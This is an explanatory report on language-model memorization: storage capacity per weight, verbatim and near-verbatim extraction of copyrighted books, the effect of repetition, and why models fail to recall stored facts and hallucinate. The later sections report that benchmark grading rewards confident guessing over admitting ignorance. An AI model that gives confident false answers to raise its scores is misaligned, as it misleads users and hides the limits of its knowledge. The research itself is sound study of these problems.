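The study measured storage in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Specifying one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048, so a string of 64 tokens carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, someone who has the model needs only −log₂ p more bits to specify that token. A model that has learned nothing gives it a probability of 1/2,048, so all 11 bits are still needed. If training raises the probability to 1/2, only one more bit is needed, so the weights hold the other 10. Adding up the bits the weights hold for every token of every string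 gives the total that the model has memorized.

Morris and colleagues then used larger and larger sets of strings. The models memorized small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size the total amount memorized stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million weights leveled off at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of roughly 36,000 complete strings. Across models of different sizes, capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight.

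Each weight in these models took up 16 bits of memory but had an average capacity of 3.51 bits, so less than a quarter of the space held information about the strings. Using 32 bits per weight raised the average capacity only to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits did not store any training data.

These figures are lower bounds, because training might not find the most efficient way to use the weights. The measured figure also depends on the length of training. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applied the same method to a model with 2.2 million weights and measured 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 training steps, but 3.95 after 256,000. With the longer run, a second group has roughly reproduced the figure that Morris and colleagues found for 32-bit weights.

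### Why other experiments give lower figures

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) measured how many facts a model can store. They invented many people, gave each one six attributes, such as a birth date, a birth city and an employer, and described them in English sentences. In their main set of biographies, the choice and order of the sentences changed each time a person was described. They counted only the facts. For example, if a person's employer is one of 256 equally likely companies, knowing the right one counts as 8 bits, however the sentence is worded.

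On this measure the models stored about 2 bits per weight. This is lower than the 3.6 bits Morris and colleagues found, partly because it measures a more useful kind of storage. Morris and colleagues counted any improvement in predicting a string in its original order, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models could use the stored facts for other purposes, such as answering a question about someone's birthday. To reach 2 bits, each fact had to appear 1,000 times during training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per weight.

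In a third experiment, described in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) gave very small models short inputs, each paired with a random answer, and estimated an even lower capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight. They counted only the information in the answers, leaving out whatever the weights store to tell thousands of similar inputs apart, which a model must do to answer correctly. Their models had only two layers and a different internal design, which may also account for some of the gap.

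| Experiment | What the model had to store | What counted | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | Every token | About 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, training all weights | Random strings | Every token | 3.95 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | Invented biographies | The facts, in any wording | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | Invented biographies | The facts, in any wording | About 1 |
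| Song and Ye | Random answers to short inputs | The answers only | About 0.785 |

The correct number depends on what is being counted. For exact text, the figure from random strings is the most relevant, and it is also among the highest.

### What 70 billion weights could hold

Llama 3.1 70B, a model that the technology company Meta released in 2024, has about 70 billion weights. At 3.6 bits each, its capacity would be:

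70 billion × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits = 31.5 gigabytes

Models of that generation trained on about 15 trillion tokens. An English token averages about four characters, and plain text uses one byte for each, so the training text comes to:

15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 trillion bytes = 60 terabytes

The text is about 1,900 times larger than the space available for it. Morris and colleagues give a much lower estimate of about 7 terabytes for 15 trillion tokens, but even that is more than 200 times the available space.

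This comparison somewhat understates what the model could store, because text can be compressed. English is full of patterns, so a good compression program can store a book in much less space than its plain text takes up. Language models also predict text very well, which helps with compression. But 252 billion bits shared among 15 trillion tokens is about one bit for every 60 tokens. To keep all the text, the model would have to rebuild each stretch of about 45 words from a single bit, which is far beyond any known compression method.

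The calculation's other weakness is that it applies a figure from tiny models to a large one. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million weights. They also trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights, but used those to test a prediction about whether an outsider could tell which texts a model had trained on. Nobody has shown that a model with 70 billion weights stores 3.6 bits per weight.

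The conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. At 16 bits per weight, Meta's model is a 140-gigabyte file, and a file can't contain more information than its own length. Even if a perfect compression program shrank the training text to a tenth of its size, and every bit of the file were used to store it, the text would still be more than 40 times too large to fit. So no model of this kind can have kept all of its training text, and adding more text makes the shortfall worse.

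Some evidence from large models also suggests that size limits how much they know. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 factual questions that ran from common knowledge to very obscure facts. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by roughly the same number of points. Newer models did no measurably better than older ones of the same size, even though developers have become much better at getting reasoning ability into small models. Li's explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store a fact such as the year a museum opened. These results fit the idea of limited storage well, though quiz scores can't confirm a specific number of bits per weight.

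### What happens when the space runs out

Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text from the web, after removing duplicates. When the text fit within the models' capacity, the models mostly memorized individual passages. Once it exceeded their capacity, they memorized less about each passage and became better at predicting text they had never seen. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that a model without room to store each passage separately has to store them in shared space, and that what the passages have in common is general knowledge about language and the world.

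Exact recall fell as the training set grew. The researchers gave each model the first 32 tokens of a 64-token passage and checked whether it could produce the rest. With a very small training set, the model succeeded every time. With a large enough one, it did no better on passages from its training text than on passages it had never seen, so its few successes were good guesses.

A model trained on far more text than it can hold still keeps some texts word for word, although this evidence suggests it should keep almost none. Removing duplicates from the training data provides the main clue to why.

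### Books that one model holds almost whole

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books used to train several models, including Meta's.

The test works through a book in passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every 10 characters. The model receives the first 50 tokens of a passage, and the researchers calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They can do this without generating any text, by multiplying the probability the model gives to the first correct token by the probability it gives to the second, given the first, and so on for all 50.

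The test is demanding because it multiplies 50 probabilities. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 60 percent, which would be impressive for a text it had never seen, the chance of getting all 50 right is about 1 in 120 billion. At 90 percent it is about 1 in 200, and at 99 percent about 3 in 5. A model can therefore predict each token well and still almost never reproduce the passage exactly. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if the probability of getting all 50 tokens right is at least 1 in 1,000, which requires an average of about 87 percent per token.

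By this standard, 96.3 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is in passages that can be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B. So are almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and about half of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*. The researchers also found that, given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the model could produce a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book. Most of the differences were in spacing, capital letters and other formatting.

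These books are exceptions. For most of the 200, less than 2 percent of the text was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta, is typical. The table shows how much of it and of *Harry Potter* each of three models would reproduce at different levels of reliability.

| Model | Book | At least 1 in 100 | At least 1 in 10 | At least 1 in 2 |
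|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on both books, so having read a book is clearly not enough to memorize it.

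Cooper and colleagues checked whether the high figures could be luck by running the test on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to counting as extractable. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could complete only a few famous passages that the book quotes, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, which almost certainly appeared elsewhere in its training data.

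Such checks also matter outside research, because lawyers now cite these experiments in court. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets out when a model's output is valid evidence of memorization, and says that people who cite this research don't always consider whether the evidence meets that standard.

The low figures are less certain than the high ones, because a longer prompt can bring out more of a book. About 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with a 50-token prompt, and nearly 80 percent with 800 tokens. So "less than 2 percent" is the share extractable with a short prompt, and the weights may hold more. Longer prompts made little difference for some books, though, and long stretches of others could not be extracted however much text the researchers supplied. The sample was also not representative, since Cooper and colleagues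 chose half of the books themselves, including a number of popular ones.

A random sample of passages from all of Books3 gives a better idea of the average, and Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6 percent of them. Companies can fairly call that a small share, but 0.6 percent of 200,000 books is as much text as 1,200 whole books, even if most of it is in scattered pieces.

Commercial chatbots can also hold nearly all of some books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered more than 92 percent of four books, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter*, nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered only 2 percent of *Beloved* and 0.1 percent of *Catch-22*.

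### Copies with small changes

A test that requires 50 identical tokens misses a copy with one comma out of place. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore allowed up to five changes, each adding, removing or replacing one token.

The researchers wanted the combined probability of all the near copies of a passage, which is difficult to calculate because there are so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just two tokens out of 50. The researchers used a search that keeps only the 20 most probable continuations at each step, then added up the probabilities of the near copies it found. The results are minimum estimates, because any near copies the search missed would raise the total.

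For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14 percent chance of producing the exact text and at least a 72 percent chance of producing either the exact text or a near copy. For Llama 2 70B, counting near copies added 1,606 passages from the novel that had failed the exact test. About 80 percent of those passages had no chance of being reproduced exactly. Sometimes the only difference was a space beside a dash, which changes the tokens but makes no difference to a reader. The researchers suggest that the model may have trained on several editions.

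The difference between the two tests grew with the size of the model. For the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, 76 *Gatsby* passages were near copies but not exact ones, compared with 1,606 for the 70-billion-weight version. Studies that count only exact copies therefore underestimate memorization most in large models.

Even so, a model can reproduce only a small share of the ordinary text it trained on. The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training text is public, on passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles it had trained on. Exact copies accounted for 1.42 percent, or 2.57 percent with small changes allowed. A search that found more near copies could raise the figure further, but 2.57 percent is far from keeping Wikipedia word for word.

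### Why repetition makes the difference

A model can memorize nearly all of *Harry Potter* even if it has room for only a tiny part of its training text. The novel is about 82,000 words long, or some 440 kilobytes of plain text. If the weights held nothing else, 31.5 gigabytes would fit about 70,000 books of that length, even without compression. One novel uses very little of that space, but this doesn't explain why the model memorized *Harry Potter* and not *Sandman Slim*.

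The best-supported explanation is repetition. A passage that appears once in training changes the weights slightly, and later text may undo the change. A passage that appears hundreds of times changes them in the same direction each time, until the model gives each token in the passage a very high probability. An exact copy requires 50 such tokens in a row, so the ability to produce one can seem to appear suddenly. Raising the probability of each token from 90 to 99 percent makes an exact copy about 120 times more likely.

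Models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this the most widely corroborated result in research on memorization, and adds that larger models need fewer repetitions. Researchers agree less on exactly how memorization grows with the number of copies, partly because they measure it in different ways. But the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that models seldom memorize passages with few duplicates.

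Much of this evidence comes from text that happened to be repeated, and repeated text may be unusual in other ways. *Hubble* (2025) addresses that problem by adding chosen passages to the training text of some models but not others. Memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the rest of the training text. A password that appeared once in a smaller collection of text was more firmly memorized than the same password in a larger one. The models could also forget a passage if it stopped appearing.

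Allen-Zhu and Li found the same pattern when they trained models on invented biographies. The models could still learn facts that appeared often even if most of the training text was useless, but they mostly failed to learn rarer ones. With seven tokens of useless text for each token of useful text, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by 95% when each fact appeared 100 times and by about 25% when each appeared 1,000 times.

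*Merlin* (2026), a paper about duplicate text, summarizes work from 2022 in which removing repeated passages from training text cut verbatim memorization to about a tenth of its previous level. It also cites a study that found near duplicates contribute about 80 percent as much to memorization as exact ones. This matters for famous books, which reach the internet in many forms, including quotations, study guides and slightly different editions. A developer who deletes only identical copies of a novel will leave most of these behind.

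*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that models can sometimes complete a passage word for word even when that exact passage never appeared in their training text. Near duplicates may explain this. Software licenses are especially easy to complete, and many share the same standard phrases. An exact completion is therefore good evidence that the model learned the wording somewhere, but not always from the document a tester has in mind.

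Llama 3.1 70B has memorized almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book, probably because the text was repeated in its training data. Cooper and colleagues could not prove that repetition was the cause, because Meta has not published the full training text and nobody can count the copies. They did confirm that the passages of *Beloved* that seven different models had memorized were famous quotations that appear many times online.

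### How training changes what survives

Repetition alone can't explain how much of a book a model memorizes, because models trained on the same book can reproduce very different amounts of it. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B, two Chinese models of similar size. Among Meta's Llama models, newer ones usually memorized more of a given book than older ones of about the same size. Larger models also generally memorize more, with exceptions for individual books.

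Repetition leads to memorization under ordinary training, but developers can prevent exact memorization by changing how a model is trained. *Apertus* (2025) describes a pair of open models trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights. The model still learns from most of a passage but is never trained to reproduce the whole sequence. The researchers added passages from old books to the training text at different frequencies and found that exact recall stayed at the level expected from chance similarity, however often a passage appeared.

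The order of the training text may matter too, but studies disagree on how. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that a lot of memorization in the Pythia models happens early in training. The Apertus team also saw signs that their models better remembered passages from earlier in training. *Hubble*, however, recommends putting sensitive text early so that the model has time to forget it. Whether the text reappears later in training could explain some of the disagreement, but nobody has shown that it does.

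Later stages of training can leave very different amounts of text in a model, depending on the method. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the examples for an arithmetic task. When they trained a model to imitate the written answers, it stored 92 percent of the information in the two-digit secrets. When they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own answers and receives a reward for good ones, it stored none. The model rarely or never guessed a secret in its own answers, so it had little or no chance to earn a reward for one. Reinforcement learning is now an important part of how companies train models, and this experiment suggests it may teach a skill while leaving little of the training text in the weights. But the experiment was small and used only one kind of task.

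### What remains of everything else

Most training text has a lasting effect on a model's weights, even if nobody can recover the wording. In some of Morris and colleagues' tests, a simple statistical check could tell which passages a model had trained on with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 means guessing, although the model could not complete any of them.

Even that trace disappears when a model trains on enough other text. Morris and colleagues predict that the same check would do no better than guessing on an average passage for models with at least 100 training tokens per weight, which they say includes all contemporary language models. Llama 3.1 70B would have more than 200 tokens per weight. A passage that appeared once may have made the model very slightly better at English, or at writing about tax law, without leaving anything that could be traced to it.

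A model is more likely to keep facts than wording, because the same fact can appear in thousands of different sentences. Each mention of Paris as the capital of France strengthens the same connection. Facts also take little space. Li calculates that a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold all the facts in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, if its training repeated them often enough. That would not include the text of the articles.

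Models know less about more obscure subjects. Li asked models to name the field of individual computer scientists and give one detail he could check, such as a real piece of their work. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not do this reliably for researchers whose work had been cited only 10 to 50 times. Their papers are public and may well have been in the model's training text, but few other people had written about them.

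## Why models fail to recall what they hold and invent what they do not

When a model can't name one real piece of work by a little-known computer scientist, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be there but the question fails to bring it out. An ordinary quiz marks the answer wrong in both cases. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates missing facts, which they call empty shelves, from unreachable ones, which they call lost keys.

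### Testing for lost keys

One of their examples is the rock band Oasis, which played its first gig at a club called the Boardwalk. A model might fail to name the band that played its first gig there, yet name the right club when asked where Oasis first played. In that case, its weights do hold the connection between the band and the club.

The researchers took their facts from Wikipedia, which developers are very likely to include in training text. Each fact connects two things, such as a band and a club. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, picked out the facts and wrote the questions, leaving out facts that were easy to guess, likely to change or open to more than one answer. After a final check by hand, 2,150 facts remained, each with ten questions:

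- Two questions test encoding. The model sees the article's text up to the point where the second half of the fact would appear, typically about 100 words. It then has to supply the missing half, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question.
- Four questions test recall, and the model sees no article. Two ask for the second half of the fact and two for the first half, in different wordings.
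- Four multiple-choice questions test whether the model can recognize the right answer.

Each model answered every question eight times. A fact counts as encoded if the model gets at least one of the two encoding questions right more than half the time. It counts as known only if the model gets each of the four recall questions right more than half the time. The researchers ran the recall questions with and without intermediate reasoning, which they call "thinking". To judge encoding, they used only answers given without thinking, because a model that reasons first might work out a fact that its weights do not hold.

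### What the models held and what they could recall

Calderon and colleagues collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 OpenAI and Google models. The strongest, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without thinking, and 11 to 12 percent even with it. More than 70 percent of GPT-5.2's errors involved facts it had encoded but failed to recall.

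Smaller models failed to encode many more of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the version with 1 billion weights failed to encode 85 percent of them, and the version with 27 billion failed to encode 23 percent. As the models grew, failures of recall made up a larger share of their errors. The highest share of facts that a Gemma model encoded but could not recall directly was 40 percent.

The high encoding figures fit the evidence that models keep often-repeated facts far better than exact wording. The figures may not hold for facts outside Wikipedia, which mostly covers fairly prominent subjects.

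Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two questions when given 100 words of the original article. It counts as known only if the model passes all four recall questions with no help. A model with a 93 percent chance of passing each recall question, independently of the others, would pass all four only about 75 percent of the time.

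The gap remains, though, even when the questions run in the same direction as the article. GPT-5 still recalled only 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded under that condition. The encoding test also seems to miss very little. If it often missed facts that were in the weights, the models would have correctly answered many questions about facts it classed as not encoded. When they answered without thinking, that happened with fewer than 0.5 percent of the facts.

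### Rare facts and reversed questions

The strongest models encode rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recall them much less often. Calderon and colleagues found this when they compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points, while the gap in recall was more than four times as large. A lack of room in the weights, the usual explanation for errors about obscure subjects, still seems right for small models.

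| Model | Kind of fact or question | Encoded facts recalled without thinking | Encoded facts recalled with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular facts | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Rare facts | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | Questions in the article's order | 82.9% | About 95% |
| GPT-5 | Reversed questions | 74% | About 93% |

The lower half of the table concerns the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues documented in 2024. They found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't say who or what B is. Anyone can search a database by either column, but a model seems to recall a fact mainly in the order in which it read it. Twelve of the 13 models in the newer study did worse on reversed questions.

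Calderon and colleagues argue that the connection exists in both directions and that models only have trouble producing the answer. Their evidence is the multiple-choice test, where reversed questions were no harder than the others and were easier for nine of the models. This is good evidence that the information is there in some form, but weaker evidence that the connection runs backward, because a list of options lets a model work forward. Given Oasis and three other bands, it can check which name leads to the Boardwalk. Without options, the question gives it no names to start from.

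Wording mattered much less. The researchers made 104 statistical comparisons between questions that stayed close to the article's phrasing and more natural versions, and found no significant effect.

### What thinking recovers

Models built to reason before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. This seems odd at first, because questions such as where Oasis first played require no reasoning.

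Thinking made a model's answers more consistent, so the researchers rejected the explanation that it helps by varying them, which would make one of the eight more likely to be right by luck. Thinking may instead let the model infer the answer from other facts, or writing about the subject may help it retrieve the fact, much as a person may recall someone's name by thinking about where they met. Calderon and colleagues favor the retrieval explanation, since thinking recovered only 5 to 20 percent of the facts that a model had not encoded. They admit that inference would also produce some of this difference between encoded and unencoded facts, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

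Thinking takes time and computing power, but the strongest models could recall between 10 and 20 percent of the facts only by thinking. To think only when needed, a model would have to recognize when its first answer is unreliable.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) looks for correct answers inside models that fail to give them. A model processes a question in layers, and researchers can try to read off which tokens the intermediate layers favor before the last layer settles the choice. The study gave 500 questions to each of eight small open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights. In 27 to 31 percent of the failures, a trained probe could pick out the first token of the correct answer from among wrong answers of the same type. A control probe, trained on random labels, did so in 10 to 15 percent.

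The researchers then strengthened the internal signal for the correct token to the level typical of the model's successes. This made the model choose that token in 83 to 92 percent of the failures, but it completed the whole answer correctly in only 31 to 38 percent. The method can't fix the problem in practice, because whoever strengthens the signal must already know the answer. In another test, the researchers used questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. Copying the internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected the first token in 56 to 89 percent of cases, while copying a state from a different question corrected it in at most 12 percent.

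These results support the idea that models, at least small ones, sometimes hold the right answer when they give a wrong one, but they don't show that this happens in most failures. The probe found no right answer in about 70 percent of the failures, and three ways of reading the layers agreed on only 10 to 16 percent of them.

When the models that Calderon and colleagues tested failed to recall a fact they had stored, they nearly always gave a false answer, whereas a person with a name on the tip of the tongue usually knows that it is missing. The models had instructions to reply with an answer and nothing else, and fewer than 5 percent of their replies were incomplete, evasive or impossible to grade.

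### A birthday that appears only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, none of them even in the right season.

Their explanation starts with the main training on a large body of text, which produces a base model. They assume that this text contains no errors and that the facts a model is asked for follow no pattern. Birthdays are an example, since a person's name doesn't reveal the date. If a model has never seen someone's birthday, any date it gives has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

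How often will that happen? Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and for 20 million of them it is the only time that person's birthday appears. A method due to Alan Turing uses such single appearances to estimate how much is still missing. A birdwatcher who has recorded 1,000 birds, 200 of them the only one of their species, should expect about one in five of her next sightings to be a species she hasn't recorded. Likewise, about 20 percent of new birthday questions, if they come from the same mix of people, will concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. If it names a date each time, its share of wrong answers will be:

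20% × 364/365 = 19.95%

Birthdays that appear only once in the training data help estimate how many are missing from it. The model may remember every birthday it read once and still make these errors, because they concern people it never read about. A real model also forgets some of what it read, which causes more errors.

The model names a date because of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she gives a 70 percent chance. A base model learns to match the probabilities in its training text, and text about birthdays normally gives a date. If the model said "I don't know" whenever it lacked the date, its output would no longer resemble the text. The full theorem, which holds with at least 99 percent probability, is:

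error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements whose subject appears in no other statement, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s at 20 percent, 364 possible wrong dates, 100 million statements and perfect calibration, the minimum is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18 percent. With only 1 million statements it falls to about 8 percent, because the formula subtracts a larger safety margin for a smaller sample.

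This result follows from a broader one about how hard it is to produce true statements. Anyone can use a language model to sort true statements from false ones by accepting those it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting them this way. For unfamiliar birthdays, the sorting is no better than chance, with a 50 percent error rate, so almost every date the model generates is wrong.

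Some false answers have nothing to do with memory. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. A related model that reasons before answering spelled the word out and counted correctly.

### Why guessing survives later training

After the main training, developers train a model further to make it useful and honest, and they could teach it to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums and say "I don't know" to everything else. Their minimum error rate applies only to calibrated models, which this system would not be.

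Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that even a model that gives up calibration will, with high probability, produce some false statements if it produces statements that were not in its training text. More training text alone will not prevent this. Their proof assumes that true statements are rare and that, judging by what the model has read, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. These assumptions are reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum it has never seen. The result does not apply to a model that repeats only what it has read and otherwise abstains, but few people would want a chatbot like that.

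Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after training because of how tests are graded. They examined ten popular tests of AI models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to produce models that guess.

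The researchers propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer. A correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50 percent and nine points at 90 percent. If a model is 80 percent sure of an answer, answering earns it an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points at the 50 percent threshold. At the 90 percent threshold, its average score would be 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 point, so it should abstain.

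Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives, and they did not train models under different grading rules to see how much the guessing would change. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 do fit the idea that later training can harm a model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

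### Why a limited memory is confident about some falsehoods

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that a model with limited memory can make confident errors even when it has seen every true fact. The paper assumes an idealized setting in which the training text has no mistakes and training finds the best possible weights. Any other claim counts as false, so the model never has to guess about claims it hasn't seen. The facts are random, like phone numbers, and make up a tiny share of all plausible claims.

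Suppose a model must recognize 10,000 valid ID numbers of 13 digits each, out of 10 trillion possible numbers. An exact list would take about 31 bits per valid number, but the model has only 10 bits for each. It could store a short fingerprint of each valid number, produced by a fixed rule with 1,024 possible results. To check a number, the model would compute its fingerprint and compare it with the stored one. Every valid number would match, but so would about 1 in 1,024 invalid numbers, by accident. Almost 10 billion invalid numbers would therefore pass, and nothing in the model's memory could distinguish them from valid ones.

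Guo and Li prove that when facts are extremely rare, no other method can beat this tradeoff. They measure errors with a standard formula that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. With b bits of memory per fact, the best possible model gives every true fact the same high confidence. It also gives that confidence to a fraction 1/2^b of false claims, and gives the rest none. Giving doubtful claims middling confidence, which a user could learn to ignore, would use the memory less efficiently.

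Abstention helps here, but it means rejecting some valid facts too. By their formula, a model with 10 bits per fact that accepts only half of the valid numbers could, at best, accept about one invalid number in 4 million instead of one in 1,024, because it would in effect use its memory for fewer facts. To accept no invalid numbers, it must either reject everything or have enough memory to list exactly what it accepts, and the size of that list grows without limit as the number of possible claims grows.

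Guo and Li tested the theory on small networks trained to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones. The information they used was within about 12 percent of the theoretical minimum, and they stored about 2 bits per weight, the same as Allen-Zhu and Li's models. Guo and Li also further trained an existing model with 2 billion weights on random ID numbers and the ISBNs of real books, and it came within 14 to 22 percent of the minimum.

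Large commercial models may not be short of memory in this sense, since the strongest ones encode nearly all the Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' test. Guo and Li reply that the total number of weights is the wrong measure. They argue that language and reasoning skills compete with random facts for the same space and do more to improve a model's predictions, so training may leave little room for the facts. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of a commercial model's capacity goes to random facts such as birthdays.

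| Source of false answers | Main assumptions | Does abstention avoid them? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts missing from the training text | Text without errors, facts without a pattern, a calibrated base model | Yes, but the model is then no longer calibrated |
| Statements that go beyond the training text | True statements are rare, and all unseen ones are equally likely to be true | Yes, if the model otherwise only repeats what it has read |
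| Too little memory for the facts | Every fact seen, facts random and rare, the best possible training | Only partly, because the model also refuses more true claims |

None of these theories distinguishes between holding a fact and being able to recall it, so they don't explain why models fail to recall facts they hold. But the argument about grading still applies, because a model that can't recall a fact scores higher on most tests by guessing than by admitting it can't.

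### Counting wrong answers and refusals separately

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that penalizes wrong answers. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models had no search or other tools and were told that it was better to admit ignorance than to answer wrongly.

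The test reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It also reports a hallucination rate, whose name is easy to misread. This is the share of wrong answers among only those questions that the model did not get right, the rest being refusals and partly correct answers. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is therefore:

(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

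A net score, which runs from −100 to 100, subtracts this share from the accuracy.

In November 2025, GPT-5 in its high-effort setting tied for the best accuracy, 39 percent, but its hallucination rate was 81 percent, meaning it gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the questions it didn't get fully right. Those wrong answers made up 49 percent of all questions, so its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was −10. Claude 4.1 Opus, an Anthropic model, had a lower accuracy of 36 percent but the best net score, 4.8. That score implies that it answered about 31 percent of all questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 49 percent. It declined to answer or gave a partial answer on about a third of the questions, compared with about an eighth for GPT-5.

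Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, answered only 16 percent of the questions correctly, yet its net score was higher than GPT-5's because it refused so often. A program that refused every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may be too generous to refusals, and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full one.

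| Model | Date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of all questions answered wrongly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | About 49% | About −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | About 49% | About 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | About 22% | About −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 68% | About 69% | About 22% | 46 |
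| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | About 59% | 11% | About 5% | 54 |

The approximate figures come from applying the formula to the published ones. The figures for 2026 are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), as it stood on 1 November. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the two years are not directly comparable. The change lowered most models' scores, so the rise in the best accuracy from 39 to 68 percent may understate the progress. But the company had originally chosen questions that were hard for 2025 models, which held down the early scores.

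Leaked questions probably don't explain the improvement. A tenth of the original questions were public, so developers could have trained on them. But across 86 models, scores on public and private questions in the new version differed by only 0.2 points on average.

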